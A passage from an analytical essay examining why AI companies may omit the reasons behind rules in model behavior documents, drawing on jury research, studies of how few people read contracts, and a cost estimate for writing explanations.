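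Anthropic got better behavior from training examples that openly weighed competing considerations, while Viscusi's jurors gave larger awards against companies that had openly weighed lives against costs. The text that best teaches a model about suicide might discuss the danger of turning a user away, the danger of continuing and the harm a wrong decision could do. A plaintiff's lawyer could use that text against the developer. Keeping it private would protect the developer only until discovery in a lawsuit, and not writing it might make the model less safe. The conflict is less severe if the text compares dangers to users without mentioning revenue, as the most successful explanation in Viscusi's study partly did.

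Jurors may judge AI companies differently from carmakers. A faulty car part causes the same kind of accident whoever is driving, but a chatbot's reply depends partly on what the user says. Jurors may therefore blame the user more, or they may be more disturbed by a machine that seemed to care. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi also found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did, so the outcome of a case may depend on who decides it. No jury has yet decided the claims against OpenAI, so we can't check the mock-jury results against a verdict about behavior rules.

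Applying the school experiments to AI companies requires even more caution. People expect elected representatives to justify themselves, and families can't easily change schools over one decision. Many chatbot users can switch products, and they may see a company's explanation as marketing, so they might give its reasons less weight than people gave the officials' explanations. But some may expect so little openness from a company that a frank reason impresses them more.

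A company's fears could explain its silence even if the experiments showed them to be exaggerated. Corporate lawyers can fear a verdict like the $4.8 billion one against GM without having read a mock-jury study. In another case against GM, over a fatal fire in a pickup truck, jurors interviewed after awarding $101 million in punitive damages repeatedly said that the company "knew" about the risk. A lawyer who had read those interviews might cut an explanation from a model spec without asking whether it was the kind that angers juries.

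## Who reads the documents

A lawyer who cuts an explanation from a model spec expects someone to read it, but other staff may leave one out because they expect that nobody will. They would have some evidence for this, since most people ignore the documents that companies ask them to accept.

### How few people read contracts

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the software.

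In an earlier version of the paper, covering 66 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) also timed the few visitors who opened the license. Half spent 29 seconds or less on it. According to Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), adults read English nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so 29 seconds is enough for about 115 words. The average license for paid software had 2,277 words. Visitors opened the license about three times as often for free software, which the researchers thought people might find more suspicious.

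Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters accepted its privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had included clauses letting NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and take a user's first-born child as payment, and 98% of the participants missed them. The few who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them. Reading may have put them off, or they may have read more because they were already wary.

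Older people did little better. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), 78% of 500 Americans aged 50 and over skipped the privacy policy, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

### Why a behavior document is different

A contract interrupts people who are trying to buy or join something. Users don't have to accept the Model Spec before asking ChatGPT a question, so an even smaller share of them probably opens it. But those who open it have chosen to, and may read more than 115 words.

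The two kinds of document also matter at different times. An arbitration clause affects a customer only if she has a dispute with the company, but a customer who asks for song lyrics encounters the rule about them immediately and may want to know why the model refused.

The two main behavior documents are long. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has about 240,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, which would take an average reader 2 hours and 48 minutes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has about 23,000 words, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, and would take 1 hour and 37 minutes.

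Few users will spend the time to read the whole Model Spec, but they can look up a single rule. Ahmed and colleagues divided the February 2025 edition into 46 statements. If the later edition has about 50 rules of equal length, each takes a little over three minutes to read. Someone who looks up one rule will probably see the reason for it only if OpenAI printed the reason alongside it.

### What outsiders can measure

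OpenAI and Anthropic can count visits to their own web pages, but outsiders have to rely on rougher evidence. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread asking whether a new Model Spec meant that ChatGPT would allow sexual content had 94,443 views. The four other threads listed under the same label had between 248 and 549 views each. Even if every view of the popular thread came from a different person, its viewers would make up about one in 2,100 of 200 million users. Many of those viewers probably wanted the answer to that question and never opened the Model Spec.

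OpenAI also keeps the document's source text on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. Activity there would mostly measure interest among programmers, who can copy a file without reading it. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that around 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules in pilot studies. They read the rules because OpenAI asked them to, so their number is weak evidence of how many people would read the document on their own. OpenAI has since invested in further public consultation, which it calls collective alignment.

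Surveys of public awareness would need careful design because people exaggerate how much they read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a report in which 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. In their own experiment, only about 22% of people that age opened one.

### Readers with influence

Some economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. A seller usually can't tell which customers have read the contract, so it has to offer all of them terms good enough to keep the careful ones. Economists call this the "informed minority" argument.

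Bakos and colleagues concluded that the few people who read software licenses are not enough to make sellers offer better terms. They estimated that a year of technical support costs a company about 20% of the product's price. If everyone who read the license refused to buy without support, including it would be profitable only if about 20% of shoppers read the license, roughly 200 times the share they observed. Shoppers did not learn about licenses from others either. In 148,552 browsing sessions, only three shoppers opened a page about license terms on any of 25 popular consumer and technology sites.

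Only a minority of people read behavior documents, but some of those readers tell many others what they found. Journalists reported on OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec when it came out. The Raine family's lawyers quoted two editions of the Spec in court, and a senior Pentagon official complained about Anthropic's constitution on television. European regulators will read the specs that developers submit under the EU's code of practice.

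Researchers turn the documents into tests. Ahmed and colleagues did this with rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) published OpenAI's own tests based on the Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

Stated reasons would help these testers. When AI judges marked models down for explaining CPR, Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the narrow wording of OpenAI's rule on imminent harm and missed its spirit. If OpenAI had added "because bad advice in an emergency can injure someone," a judge could have checked whether the instructions were likely to injure anyone, instead of looking for a disclaimer.

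Readers can also influence the rules. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, including published critiques. A few hundred attentive readers may affect its contents more than millions of users who never open it.

A company might not want some of these readers, particularly plaintiffs' lawyers. But if it withholds its reasons to keep such readers from seeing them, its motive is fear of liability, and it can't also say that it left the reasons out because nobody would read them.

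### Writing for people and writing for Claude

OpenAI says it writes primarily for people and Anthropic says it writes primarily for Claude, but the difference is less clear in the documents themselves. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI describes only the overview as mainly for human readers. It calls the rest "direct instructions to the model" and puts any commentary in separate blocks. OpenAI could easily add reasons to these blocks without changing the instructions.

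Anthropic writes in its constitution that "we try to explain any rules we do want Claude to follow." It explains them because it expects this to improve Claude's behavior, and that benefit doesn't depend on how many people read the explanations. If human readership determined how much a company explained, we would expect OpenAI to explain more than Anthropic.

Writing for a model can still make a document harder for people to use. The legal scholar Yuval Shany and three co-authors criticize the constitution for this (Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic says that it favored precision over accessibility and that some of the topics may interest human readers less. Mor and colleagues reply that the constitution deals with questions that directly affect people, and that Anthropic doesn't explain or justify its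 assumption that they won't be interested. They argue that if Anthropic thinks the public will find the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

They also doubt that Claude is the only intended audience, because some passages, such as the discussion of whether to use rules or broader principles, seem written for people. They still welcome the document's openness, including the admission that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over users'.

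A public version could be much shorter. At 2,500 words, it would take about ten and a half minutes to read. But whoever shortens the text might keep the rules and cut the reasons, because a rule is easier to understand without its reason than a reason is without its rule. The public would then get a list of unexplained instructions, even though the original explains many of them.

### What a hundred reasons would cost

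Adding a 25-word reason to each of 100 unexplained rules would take 2,500 words, which would lengthen a document the size of the Model Spec by about 6%.

Writing down a reason takes little time if the drafter already knows it, but other people have to approve the text. OpenAI names eight departments and functions that comment on its Model Spec. The following estimate uses invented but plausible times for a company organized that way.

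| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 15 minutes for each reason | 25 |
| Legal review | 45 minutes for each reason | 75 |
| Comments from seven other departments | 10 minutes per department for each reason | 117 |
| Settling disagreements | Two one-hour meetings of eight people for each of 20 disputed reasons | 320 |
| Total | | 537 |

Writing takes less than 5% of the time. At $200 an hour, it costs $5,000 out of a project total of about $107,000. Meetings account for most of the total, because colleagues who agree on a rule may have different reasons for it.

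Low readership would be a good excuse if these costs grew with the number of users, as the cost of technical support does. But a company pays for an explanation once, apart from occasional revisions. Let *C* be the total cost, *N* the number of users and *v* the average value to the company of one user reading the reasons. Explaining the rules pays if the share of users who read the reasons, *r*, satisfies

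$$r > \frac{C}{Nv}$$

If each reader is worth $1 to a company with 200 million users, publishing the reasons pays for itself once about one user in 1,900 reads them. The software shoppers read licenses slightly more often than that, though users may well open a behavior document less often. A company with 200,000 users would need more than half of them to read the reasons, or one in 40 if it paid only for the writing. Low readership therefore gives a small company a much better excuse than it gives OpenAI.

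The formula leaves out readers who are worth far more than $1, such as a researcher who finds a mistake in a rule, and readers who could cost the company money, such as a plaintiff's lawyer.

OpenAI has also already paid for most of the document, which would make little sense if it thought the readership too small to matter.

Low readership could still affect individual employees' choices. Someone drafting the profanity rule might reasonably guess that few people would read it, and decide not to spend fifteen minutes writing a reason.

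The rule on creators' rights is different because many users run into it and lawyers would want to check any explanation. If OpenAI's departments would need several meetings to agree on why its models won't print song lyrics, the disagreement or the legal risk would still be an obstacle to publishing a reason even if every user read the Model Spec.
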